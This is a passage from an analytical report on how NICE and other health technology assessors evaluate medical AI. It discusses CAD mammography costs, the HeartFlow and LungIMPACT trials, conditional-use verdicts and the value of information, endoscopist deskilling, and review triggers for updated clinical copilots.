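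Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). If the 227 are all the cancers that at least one method found, both methods found only 170 of them, and each missed nearly 30 that the other found. The researchers saw no significant difference in type between the cancers found only by two readers and those found only by one reader with CAD, which makes it more reasonable to treat the methods as equivalent. But single readers with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% under double reading.

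That half a percentage point in recalls made CAD more expensive than a second reader. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, calculated the cost per 1,000 women for a large screening unit. Removing the second reader saved £1,176. Equipment, maintenance and training cost £639, which left a saving of £537. But the unit would recall five more women for extra tests, at £153 per woman, which added £764. CAD therefore cost £227 more than the second reader it replaced, and £590 more in a small unit.

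The result was sensitive to the assumptions. If CAD had raised recalls by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, a large unit would have saved £76 per 1,000 women. Because radiologists' time is expensive, CAD would have saved £320 if they had done all the reading, but it would have cost £849 more if cheaper staff had done it all. When Guerriero and colleagues varied the assumptions together, CAD had only an 8% chance of being cost-effective in a large unit. They also left out the cost of a third reader to settle disagreements, and including it might have made the result worse.

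The NHS did not replace its second readers with CAD. The British assessment was incomplete, since it measured cancers found rather than health outcomes, but it used the right comparator and came before the NHS had committed to CAD. The same calculation could favour newer AI, because in the English model described earlier, an AI reader was slightly more specific than two human readers and so would not add the extra recalls that made CAD too expensive.

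### A forecast saving for heart patients

NICE's assessment of a heart test went wrong at a later stage. People with chest pain may have a narrowing in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. A CT scan can show the narrowing but often leaves doubt about whether it restricts blood flow. To find out, a cardiologist can pass a thin tube into the artery, a procedure called invasive coronary angiography, and measure the pressure on each side of the narrowing. Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, and a value of 0.80 or less usually means that flow is restricted. Software from the American company HeartFlow estimates FFR from the CT scan by simulating blood flow, which can spare some patients the invasive test.

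NICE's *HeartFlow FFRCT for estimating fractional flow reserve from coronary CT angiography* (2017) forecast a saving of £214 per patient, and at least £9.1 million for the NHS in England by 2022, because fewer patients would need invasive tests and treatment. The NICE committee called the saving "plausible and likely to be realised in practice", provided hospitals had a suitable scanner.

The FORECAST trial tested the idea on 1,400 patients at 11 British chest pain clinics. Curzen, Nicholas and colleagues (2021) reported the nine-month results in *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography in the assessment*. HeartFlow paid for the trial but had no role in running or analysing it. Everyone in one group was due to have a CT scan first, and HeartFlow analysed the scans that showed a narrowing of at least 40%. Doctors treated the other group as they normally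 would.

| Over nine months | Usual care | CT with HeartFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Average cardiac cost per patient | £1,491 | £1,605 |
| Median cardiac cost per patient | £670 | £600 |
| Patients who had invasive angiography | 175 (25%) | 136 (19%) |
| Angiograms that found no significant blockage | 62 | 30 |
| Patients who had a stent or bypass | 97 (14%) | 102 (15%) |
| Patients who died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart trouble | 10.6% | 10.2% |

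With HeartFlow's software, fewer patients had an invasive test, and fewer of those tests turned out to be unnecessary. But the average cost per patient was £114 higher, instead of the expected £214 lower. The increase could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from £112 lower to £337 higher. The median cost was lower, but a small number of expensive patients raised the average, which matters because the health service pays for every patient.

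If the £214 saving applies to every patient who starts the process, as the trial's figures do, it lies outside that interval. But it might apply only to patients whose scans HeartFlow analysed, just under a third of the group. The saving would then average roughly £70 per patient across the group, which the trial's results do not rule out.

### Where the HeartFlow model went wrong

The largest expected savings were in patients who would otherwise go straight to invasive angiography. PLATFORM, an earlier non-randomised study, had reported a 32% difference in costs for these patients. But only 7% of the usual-care patients in FORECAST went straight to invasive angiography, and 63% had a CT scan first. NICE had updated its chest pain guideline to favour CT as the first test while it was developing the HeartFlow guidance, so the comparator was changing during the assessment.

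The remaining savings were too small to cover the cost of the software. HeartFlow analysed 220 scans, and its group had 26 fewer invasive angiograms than the usual care group, so the saving from each avoided angiogram had to cover more than eight analyses. Doctors also ordered 222 fewer stress tests, which show how the heart copes with exertion, but 228 more CT scans. The software could not analyse 15% of the scans doctors sent. Quality of life improved equally in both groups, so there was no measured health gain to weigh against the higher average cost.

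Dave Fornell, editor of a cardiology news site, reported the trial's main result in October 2020 (Fornell, 2020). In May 2021, two months before the full paper came out, NICE updated its guidance to reflect new prices, raising its estimate of the saving to £391 per patient and at least £9.4 million in total by 2022 (NICE). The £391 saving conflicts with the trial's confidence interval even if it applies to just under a third of patients, because that is still about £123 per patient across the whole group. NICE has since moved the guidance to its HealthTech programme without changing the content.

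Defenders of the software could reasonably reply that FORECAST might have understated what HeartFlow adds, because so many usual-care patients already had CT. Kira, Gabara and colleagues examined this in 2025 in *Comparison of Computed Tomogram Coronary Angiography (CTCA) alone versus CTCA with selective*. They looked at the 912 patients for whom doctors, before knowing the patient's group, had said they would choose CT as the first test. The median cost was £594 in both groups. In the HeartFlow group, fewer patients needed further non-invasive tests (43 compared with 72), and patients had a final treatment plan after 64 days instead of 75.

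These are real advantages for patients, but they do not support the forecast saving. Invasive angiography was about as common in both groups (17% and 19%), so most of the reduction in the main trial came from patients whose doctors would have chosen some other first test. For them the trial introduced both the CT scan and the software, and the scan may explain much of the reduction. Kira and colleagues, one of whom works for HeartFlow, compare medians, which the most expensive patients barely affect. They recommend a randomised trial of CT alone against CT with the software, which is the comparison a hospital now needs.

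A committee could still recommend the test because it avoids invasive procedures. It should then say that the test costs about the same as usual care, or slightly more, and ask whether sparing patients the procedure is worth any extra cost.

### A warning system that did not change outcomes

During labour, midwives and doctors often monitor the baby's heartbeat continuously. Some patterns can mean that the baby is short of oxygen, and staff sometimes miss or misread them. Software that interpreted the heartbeat patterns and warned staff could prevent deaths and brain damage.

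In the INFANT trial, published in 2017, researchers in the UK and Ireland randomly assigned about 47,000 women to continuous monitoring with or without the software's interpretation. About 0.7% of babies in each group died or became seriously ill around the time of birth, and the children's development at age two was also similar between the groups.

The comparison was fair because both groups had the monitoring and only the software differed. A warning helps only if the software recognises a dangerous pattern that staff would have missed, staff believe it, and they have enough time and a free operating theatre to deliver the baby before the harm is done. The trial's main result does not show which of these steps failed. If staff already recognised most dangerous traces, the software could add little. If babies came to harm because staff responded slowly, the hospital would have done better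 to spend the money on a faster response. A study of how accurately the software read stored traces could not have distinguished between these explanations.

INFANT also could not rule out a small benefit. The ratio of poor outcomes between the groups was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a reduction of up to 18% remains possible. By the formula used earlier for breast screening, detecting a 15% reduction would take more than 80,000 women in each group. The trial is good evidence against a benefit large enough to make the software an obvious purchase, but a hospital that claims a small benefit has no evidence for it.

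### Different failures need different remedies

Better modelling would not have prevented the American spending on CAD, because nobody had to consult a model before paying. Medicare needed a comparison in ordinary clinics, and registries were collecting the necessary data from 1998. There was a model for HeartFlow, but NICE needed to check its assumptions about usual care and revise the estimated saving once the trial had tested it. Assessment worked for INFANT because the trial gave hospitals a reason not to assume a benefit, though it cost money and disappointed people who expected the software to work.

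British assessors have tended to examine accuracy more closely than the assumptions that caused trouble for HeartFlow. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* (Shinkins, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 22 UK assessments that combined accuracy studies with an economic model. All 22 explored what would happen if the accuracy figures were wrong, but only 11 searched systematically for evidence of what happened to patients after the test. Of the 15 that reported any such evidence, three had enough to pool. An assessor who varied only the accuracy of HeartFlow's software would have missed that most patients were already having CT.

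Software also changes while researchers study it. The 2007 results for CAD came from film mammograms and a product its maker had already updated. Guerriero and colleagues had to assume that CAD would perform on digital images as it had on film. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* found too little evidence to say whether CAD could replace a reader, and noted that the technology had advanced since its literature search. A company can therefore nearly always object that a study tested an old version.

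The reply is sometimes fair. Kira and colleagues say that fewer HeartFlow analyses fail now than during FORECAST because scanners and scanning methods have improved. But the company should have to show that the new version changes the result. In 2007 the CAD researchers knew of no study in ordinary clinics in which newer versions found more cancers. HTA bodies do not deal with new versions consistently. Basu, Eggington and colleagues (2025), in *OD34 Consideration Of Medical Device Characteristics In Health Technology Assessment*, examined the methods of 13 agencies and found that NICE's guidelines covered learning curves, successive versions, changing prices and effects on the organisation, but its published evaluations did not always address them.

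CAD's record is only indirect evidence about modern AI readers, which are more accurate and have been tested in a randomised trial, MASAI. A hospital should not reject a new product because CAD disappointed, but it should be wary of results from enriched test sets. Lehman warned in the Radiological Society of North America's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening* that reader studies of AI are unlikely to translate directly into community practice, because the test sets contain more cancers and the readers usually have experience with computer assistance.

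Early payment also makes later research harder. By 2012, 83% of the screening mammograms in Lehman's network of clinics were digital and read with CAD. Once most clinics have a device, the few without it are likely to be unusual in other ways, and researchers who want to run a trial have to persuade radiologists to give up what they regard as normal care. A fair comparison of CAD would have been easiest before 2002, when more than 95% of American screening mammograms were still read without it.

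## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Few assessments end with evidence good enough to settle the matter, so HTA bodies have options besides yes and no. When Medicare began paying for CAD, for example, it could have paid only the clinics that took part in a study.

### Four verdicts

A committee at NICE can reach one of four verdicts on an AI product.

| Verdict | When the committee chooses it | Who pays |
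|---|---|---|
| Can be used | There is enough evidence of benefit and value for money | The NHS, from its core budget |
| Can be used while evidence is collected | Benefit and value for money are plausible, and hospitals can manage the risks | The NHS pays for the product, and the company finds the money for the studies |
| More research needed | The evidence is absent, weak or too uncertain | The company, a research funder or another source outside the core budget |
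| Should not be used | The evidence does not support the product, and more evidence is unlikely to help | Nobody |

The committee can also limit a favourable verdict to certain patients, settings or trained staff.

Conditional use is mainly for early use assessment, NICE's faster route for products that have regulatory approval but little evidence. In a routine assessment, a committee can choose it only in exceptional circumstances. The committee has to list the uncertainties that matter for its next decision and could realistically be resolved within three years. Longer periods, like the four years NICE gave the colonoscopy products, are meant to be rare.

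The company then organises the studies. NICE checks after six months that they have started and asks about progress every year. It can withdraw its recommendation if the company stops cooperating, if a safety concern arises, or if the studies will not answer the question. Hospitals are supposed to use the product only while the studies are under way, so a hospital that signs a ten-year contract based on a three-year recommendation will find it expensive to stop. NICE advises hospitals to remember this limit when they negotiate contracts.

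### What better evidence is worth

A committee can calculate the most that further research could be worth. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information.

Suppose an AI tool has a 60% chance of producing a net monetary benefit of £50 per patient and a 40% chance of losing £40. If the committee adopts it now, the average gain per patient is

0.6 × £50 − 0.4 × £40 = £14

Refusing the tool gains nothing, so a committee that had to decide today and could never reconsider should adopt it, despite a 40% chance of being wrong. If the committee could learn the truth first, it would adopt the tool only if it worked:

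0.6 × £50 + 0.4 × £0 = £30

Knowing the truth is therefore worth up to £16 per patient. If the tool would serve 100,000 patients over its lifetime, the total is at most £1.6 million. A trial that cost £2 million could not be worth running, however good its design, but one that cost £300,000 might be.

Real trials are sometimes wrong. Suppose a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the tool works. The committee would have a 48% chance of adopting a good tool and an 8% chance of adopting a bad one, for an average gain of £20.80 per patient. The trial is worth £6.80 per patient, less than half the value of a trial that is always right. A trial that was right only 65% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a bad result the expected gain from adoption would still be slightly positive.

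Research is valuable only if some possible result would change the decision. In the American model of AI for 3D mammography, the AI was poor value in 98% of runs, so a better estimate of its accuracy would probably not change the decision. Research on the polyp-detection products that NICE modelled would also be worth little, even though they were about as likely to be cost-effective as not, because the differences were so small that the loss from a wrong decision would be small. It would be worth much more if the model's estimate of their effect on cancer is wrong.

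### Waiting, and what nobody can undo

The calculation so far assumes that we learn the right answer immediately. Suppose instead that hospitals would use the tool for 20,000 patients a year for five years, and that a trial at a few hospitals costs £300,000 and gives the right answer after two years. The table shows the average total gain from each decision, first if hospitals can stop using the tool at no cost, and then if installation costs them £2 million that they cannot recover.

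| Decision | Stopping costs nothing | £2 million installation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | £0 | £0 |
| Adopt for good, with no trial | £1.4 million | −£0.6 million |
| Use only in research until the trial reports | £1.5 million | £0.3 million |
| Use everywhere during the trial, then decide | £2.06 million | £0.06 million |

If stopping costs nothing, conditional use is best. The 40,000 patients treated during the trial gain £14 each on average, or £560,000 in total, which they would lose if everyone waited. Including the installation cost makes waiting better, because there is a 40% chance that hospitals will pay it for a tool they then remove. In this example, waiting is better whenever the installation cost exceeds £1.4 million.

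NICE applies the same reasoning without calculating a figure. The more money hospitals could not recover if they stopped using a product, the more confident its committee should be that the product offers value. A different way of charging can reduce the risk. A yearly software subscription may be easy to cancel, but staffing may be harder to restore. A breast screening unit that lets its second readers retire because it has an AI reader would need years to train replacements.

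Conditional use also depends on the trial being completed. If every hospital installs the tool and none will go without it for comparison, the committee never learns the answer. It has then adopted the tool permanently and gains £1.4 million, or £1.1 million if researchers have already spent the trial's budget. Keeping the tool in research would have gained £1.5 million. With no installation cost, conditional use is better only if the trial has more than about a 42% chance of being completed. NICE committees are meant to consider how a recommendation would affect studies already under way.

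### NICE's record to 2026

Conditional use is now common. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, who work at NICE, counted 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026. NICE used early use assessment for 28 of the 33. In 23 (85%) of the 27 evaluations it had published, NICE recommended conditional or routine access to at least some of the products.

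That percentage counts topics, so an evaluation that allowed one product out of ten would count the same as one that allowed all ten. The gaps in the evidence are more informative. In 15 of the 27 published evaluations, the committee classed better data on effectiveness as essential, because studies had not compared the product with standard care or had not followed people for long enough. NICE has often let products into the NHS without the comparison that HTA depends on, on condition that someone makes it later.

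Harmala and colleagues do not give the number of products that have since moved to routine use or lost their recommendation. For AI products, that number may still be small. NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* mentions 17 published evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023, and few of those products can have reached the end of the standard three-year period.

### AI for chest X-rays

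NICE's committee decided against conditional use for software that reads chest X-rays. A GP who suspects lung cancer usually sends the patient for an X-ray. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer reports on it, and if it looks suspicious the patient has a CT scan. Delay matters because doctors often find lung cancer late. In 2018, more than 65% of UK cases were diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. The software can mark abnormal areas on X-rays and move suspicious ones to the front of the queue.

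NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers 14 products, but its assessors found no evidence for ten of them. The 11 studies they found were all retrospective, and none compared clinicians with and without the software in patients referred by GPs. These patients are less likely to have cancer than hospital patients, and their disease may be less advanced and harder to see.

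The committee accepted that patients needed faster reports, and thought that reordering the queue might be the software's most useful function. It could not tell whether the software would find more cancers or would mainly send healthy people for CT scans and overload the scanners. It concluded that more research was needed, but that hospitals already using the software could continue if they evaluated it properly and a clinician still reviewed every X-ray.

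In June 2023, three months before NICE published its guidance, the government announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to introduce such software for chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Because the fund was separate from the core budget, spending it did not contradict NICE's verdict, and NICE expected evaluations at the funded trusts to help fill the gaps it had listed. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World, reports that officials designed the fund to avoid small trials and put AI straight into everyday practice.

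### What evaluators of the rollout found

Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that only 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software by November 2024. Buying it, connecting it and training staff took so long that the researchers could not study its use in the first phase of their evaluation. Only eight of the 11 regional networks had submitted data on how their services performed before the software was introduced.

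In its second phase, the same team studied the software in actual use. In the Nuffield Trust interview *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the team said that costs were lower and health outcomes slightly better than in the period just before the software was introduced, but the gain in QALYs was negligible. Some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the evaluators could not explain why. Staff generally liked the software and saw it as a second pair of eyes.

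If costs fell and health did not suffer, the software would be worth having for the saving alone. But the evidence came from a before-and-after comparison, and the trusts reconstructed their implementation costs afterwards, with notable gaps. Many trusts were poorly equipped to measure what the software did. One of the evaluators, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, was surprised that this did not seem to have affected which sites got the money. A government that wants evidence from a rollout has to choose sites that can measure the results.

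### The LungIMPACT trial

A randomised trial answered part of the question more reliably. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts. Software called qXR read all of them, and on randomly chosen days it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on those immediately.

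| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner, and their cancers were at similar stages. The 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way. Woznitza and colleagues call the result conclusive. That is fair if the question is whether there was a large gain, but the trial cannot rule out a gain of a few days.

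In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Woznitza attributes the delay to what happens after the X-ray is reported. Patients have to hear the result, get a CT appointment and see a specialist. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Of the 2,766 CT scans done within two weeks, only 477 met that limit.

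*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and much smaller trial that changed the steps LungIMPACT left unchanged. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without AI. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be much smaller, but a hospital that wants faster diagnoses should estimate the cost of this option as well as the software.

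NICE had asked for a comparison of AI with no AI, but in LungIMPACT staff could see the software's marks in both groups, and only the reordering of the queue differed. The software might still help by finding cancers that people miss. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, it had marked something abnormal on an X-ray that a human had reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the human reader found an abnormality. At the same rate, there would be about 1,250 such patients among the 2.2 million people English GPs send for chest X-rays each year.

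Not all of them could have had an earlier diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues counted an X-ray as abnormal if the software marked anything, including an enlarged heart, so the software may not have marked the cancer. The staff could also see the mark when they wrote the report. The software disagreed with the report on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed most of these disagreements and found that about four out of five of those they reviewed needed no action. (The paper's abstract says 24% needed action, but that figure seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Sending every patient with a disputed mark for a CT scan would overwhelm the scanners. Research on how to identify the few who need one would probably be worth more than another study of the queue.

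### Rollout to every trust

In June 2026, three months after both sets of results, ministers promised £20 million to take the software to every NHS trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes the software as proven. Its main evidence is that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Like the evaluation, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of case. They also measure the time taken to analyse scans, which LungIMPACT had already found could fall without speeding up diagnosis.

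The government also says that over 4 million people have had a faster diagnosis or all-clear. That figure seems to include everyone whose X-ray the software read, many of whom would have got their results just as soon without it. NICE has renumbered its 2023 guidance but still recommends more research.

Later results do not include the missing comparison. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays led to 209 new diagnoses of cancer in the lungs, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. To determine what the software added, an assessor would need to know how many of these cancers doctors would have found without it, and how soon. A randomised trial in Glasgow is testing prioritisation again.

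### The cost of delay

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026), which supports faster adoption, argues that health systems closely examine the possible harms of a new technology but rarely measure the harm of carrying on without it. People blame governments for harm they visibly cause, but seldom for harm that was already happening. The institute wants regulators to compare AI with the care patients actually get, and to monitor it closely once it is in use. One of its examples is Kenya, which has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people and may need over 5,000.

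HTA already works largely this way, since it normally compares a technology with usual care and includes the harm of waiting in the calculation, as with the £560,000 in the earlier example. But estimating that harm requires an estimate of how much the technology helps patients. In 2023 someone could reasonably have argued that, in every month without AI prioritisation, lung cancer patients were waiting weeks longer than necessary. LungIMPACT suggests that in the NHS they were waiting a few days longer at most, and perhaps no longer at all.

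The institute's argument is stronger where X-rays would otherwise go unread. Woznitza and colleagues extend their finding only to services that already review X-rays fairly quickly. In a Kenyan clinic where an X-ray might wait weeks for a radiologist, the same software could bring a diagnosis forward by much more, provided the patient can then get a CT scan and treatment. Waiting for a large trial could lead to more deaths there than in England.

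### Whether conditional access becomes permanent

The opposing fear is that a health system will not withdraw a technology once it has adopted it, whatever the studies find. CAD is the clearest precedent. The chest X-ray software seems to be another, since the national rollout is going ahead although the evaluators found almost no health gain and NICE has not reassessed it.

But NICE never granted the chest X-ray software conditional use. Ministers paid for it from a separate fund, so NICE had no recommendation to withdraw. The case is good evidence that politicians can commit to a product ahead of its assessment. It is weak evidence about NICE's own scheme, which has deadlines and grounds for withdrawal. That scheme will be tested when a popular product reaches the end of its three years without the promised studies, and the fear is justified if NICE lets such products stay.

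Breast screening in England is proceeding in the opposite order. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million, three-year study of nearly 700,000 women. That is only about 60% of the number needed for a good chance of detecting a fall in interval cancers as small as the one in MASAI.

A service can sometimes expand access and gather evidence at the same time, because a rollout takes years and some hospitals have to go last. In November 2024, 42 of the 66 funded trusts were still waiting for their chest X-ray software. If NHS England had chosen the order at random, those trusts could have served as a comparison group without making any more patients wait. About half of England's trusts were still without the software when ministers announced the national rollout, so the NHS could still randomise the order for them. It could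 then compare cancer stage and time to diagnosis in trusts with and without the software, which LungIMPACT could not do. The trusts would first need to be able to record those outcomes, and many in the first wave could not.

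## Keeping a decision valid as the system and its comparator change

A committee that allows the use of an AI system for three years relies on studies from before that period. The developer may change the system every month, and clinicians who get used to it may perform differently without it. Hill and colleagues use the term evidence decay for the way studies lose relevance when the system in use, or the care around it, is no longer what researchers studied.

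### Changes behind an unchanged name

Hill and colleagues' main example is the copilot inside the electronic patient record. Several changes can make it behave differently:

- The supplier updates the language model, or buys it from another company that does.
- The supplier or the hospital changes which records and guidelines the copilot can read.
- Someone rewrites the prompts, the standing instructions that shape its drafts.
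- The supplier tightens or loosens the safety filters.
- The hospital changes what the copilot may do without a clinician's approval.

A new language model may come with a new version number, but other changes often do not, even though they can have large effects. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 draft notes contain a serious mistake, and the doctors who must sign each draft catch 17 of those mistakes. If the hospital lets the copilot write directly into the record, all 20 mistakes reach it instead of three. A study of signed drafts no longer describes the risk to patients.

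Hospitals and assessors may not notice such changes because the supplier can make them remotely. Hill and colleagues also cite a scan of generative AI products in development. For many of these products, the model used was not stated.

Evidence goes out of date faster for some AI systems than for others. Hill and colleagues think ordinary HTA can handle an X-ray tool that runs on a hospital's own computers, gives one yes-or-no answer and rarely changes, so assessors can save most of the effort described below for systems that change often.

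### How AI can change care without AI

Usual care changes for many reasons. CT became the first test for chest pain while NICE was assessing HeartFlow. Doctors start using chatbots before their hospital has approved one. Using the AI system under assessment can also change how well staff work without it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether endoscopists became less skilled after working with AI. Four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a trial, and it then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. All 19 endoscopists had done more than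 2,000 colonoscopies.

Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a prompt concentrate less without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on.

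The study compared two periods, and something other than the use of AI may have changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, or how long endoscopists spent looking for polyps. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

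The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists were probably missing mostly less dangerous growths. But those figures are based on only about 90 advanced adenomas, too few to detect a modest change.

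### Later studies of lost skill

A Norwegian trial is the best test so far of whether the loss lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table compares the results with the Polish ones.

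| Patients in whom endoscopists found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced endoscopists (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced endoscopists (any polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced endoscopists (any polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. Less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had it, but showed no clear lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients and endoscopists.

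Pedersen and colleagues point out that the last column measures different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary lapse in attention that disappears once people no longer expect help.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The less experienced group had roughly 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

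*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one Japanese centre for three years after it put detection software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included developers of the software.

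Endoscopists at the Japanese centre worked both with and without the software, so no group was unaffected by it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) concedes that this makes it hard to separate the software's direct effect from any change in skill. The researchers also found 31 invasive cancers in patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. They attribute this to chance or to unmeasured differences between the patients, but such differences would also weaken the rest of the comparison.

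In contrast to Budzyń's study, a smaller Polish one, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported that trainees who learned with AI later scored better on quality measures. It included only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about loss of skill from using AI. In colonoscopy, a temporary fall in detection while AI is used part of the time is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and there is no good evidence yet of a lasting fall.

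### Which "without AI" to compare with

Even a temporary fall in unaided performance could distort an assessment. In the Polish study, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in about 30 more patients per 1,000 than on days when the software was off, but in about 30 fewer than before it was installed. Chance could explain either gap, but a hospital could reach opposite conclusions about the software depending on which comparison it used.

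Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in randomised trials may come from worse performance in the control group. The 44 colonoscopy trials found a difference of eight percentage points, but if performance in every control group had fallen by six points, the true gain would be only two. The Norwegian and Japanese results make that extreme case unlikely, but the problem could affect any trial in which the same staff alternate between working with and without AI.

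A hospital without AI should compare a system with staff who have never used one, but a hospital deciding whether to renew its contract should compare the system with what its own staff would achieve after giving it up. If they have lost skill, the system could be worth renewing even if it was not worth buying in the first place. The supplier could then raise the price, and the hospital would have little choice but to pay. An assessor should include this risk when judging whether to buy the system.

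To find out whether staff performance has changed, the hospital has to measure it before installing the software. It should record the outcome, the patients' characteristics and the time spent on each examination. Detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 25% would take about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period, by the formula used earlier for breast screening. That is more than four times as many as the Polish researchers had from before installation.

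An old baseline also becomes less useful as patients, equipment and staff change. A control group that continues without AI avoids this problem, provided its staff do not use the system on other days. Researchers can ensure this by randomly choosing which hospitals or clinicians get the system, instead of which patients or days. This design needs more patients, because hospitals and clinicians differ from one another. A gradual rollout can provide a control group for a while.

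Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. If those who start with AI later do worse without it than those who have not yet used it, the software has probably had a lasting effect on them.

### Tying guidance to a version and its settings

Hill and colleagues want NICE guidance to apply only to the version, settings and use that the committee assessed. A recommendation might cover the copilot when it writes drafts for a doctor to sign and has access to the patient's record and national guidelines. A hospital that let the same product order tests would then be acting outside the guidance.

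Guidance that covers only one exact version is hard to apply to software that a supplier runs remotely. If the supplier replaces the approved version a month later, the hospital may be unable to keep it and would then have no recommended version to use. The guidance therefore has to allow some changes, and someone must decide in advance which ones matter.

### Changes that trigger a review

To decide which changes matter, Hill and colleagues propose a short list that should always prompt a review:

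- a new purpose or claim
- different patients or a different care setting
- a different role in the care pathway, or more freedom to act without a person
- major new connections to patient records or other software
- changes to the safety controls

A review should also follow signs of trouble in use, such as new safety problems, worse performance for some groups of patients, or a clear change in costs. Whether a review is due would then depend on how much the system had changed as well as on the date.

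Someone has to report these events, and the supplier may not know that a hospital has started using the system for a new purpose. Hill and colleagues recommend contracts that state who monitors changes, who keeps the version record and who asks for a review.

The list has no trigger for gradual changes to the comparator. If the hospital's staff became less skilled at working without AI, the software could perform as before and no trigger would apply. An assessor could add one for a large change in results without AI, but only if the hospital still collects those results.

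### Agreeing on updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles expected updates through a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what standard the updated system must meet and how each change could affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

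Hill and colleagues want suppliers to give NICE such a plan or an equivalent. NICE would use it to decide in advance which updates need another review, but would not approve the plan itself. For systems that learn from routine use, the plan should also state which data they learn from and how often they update.

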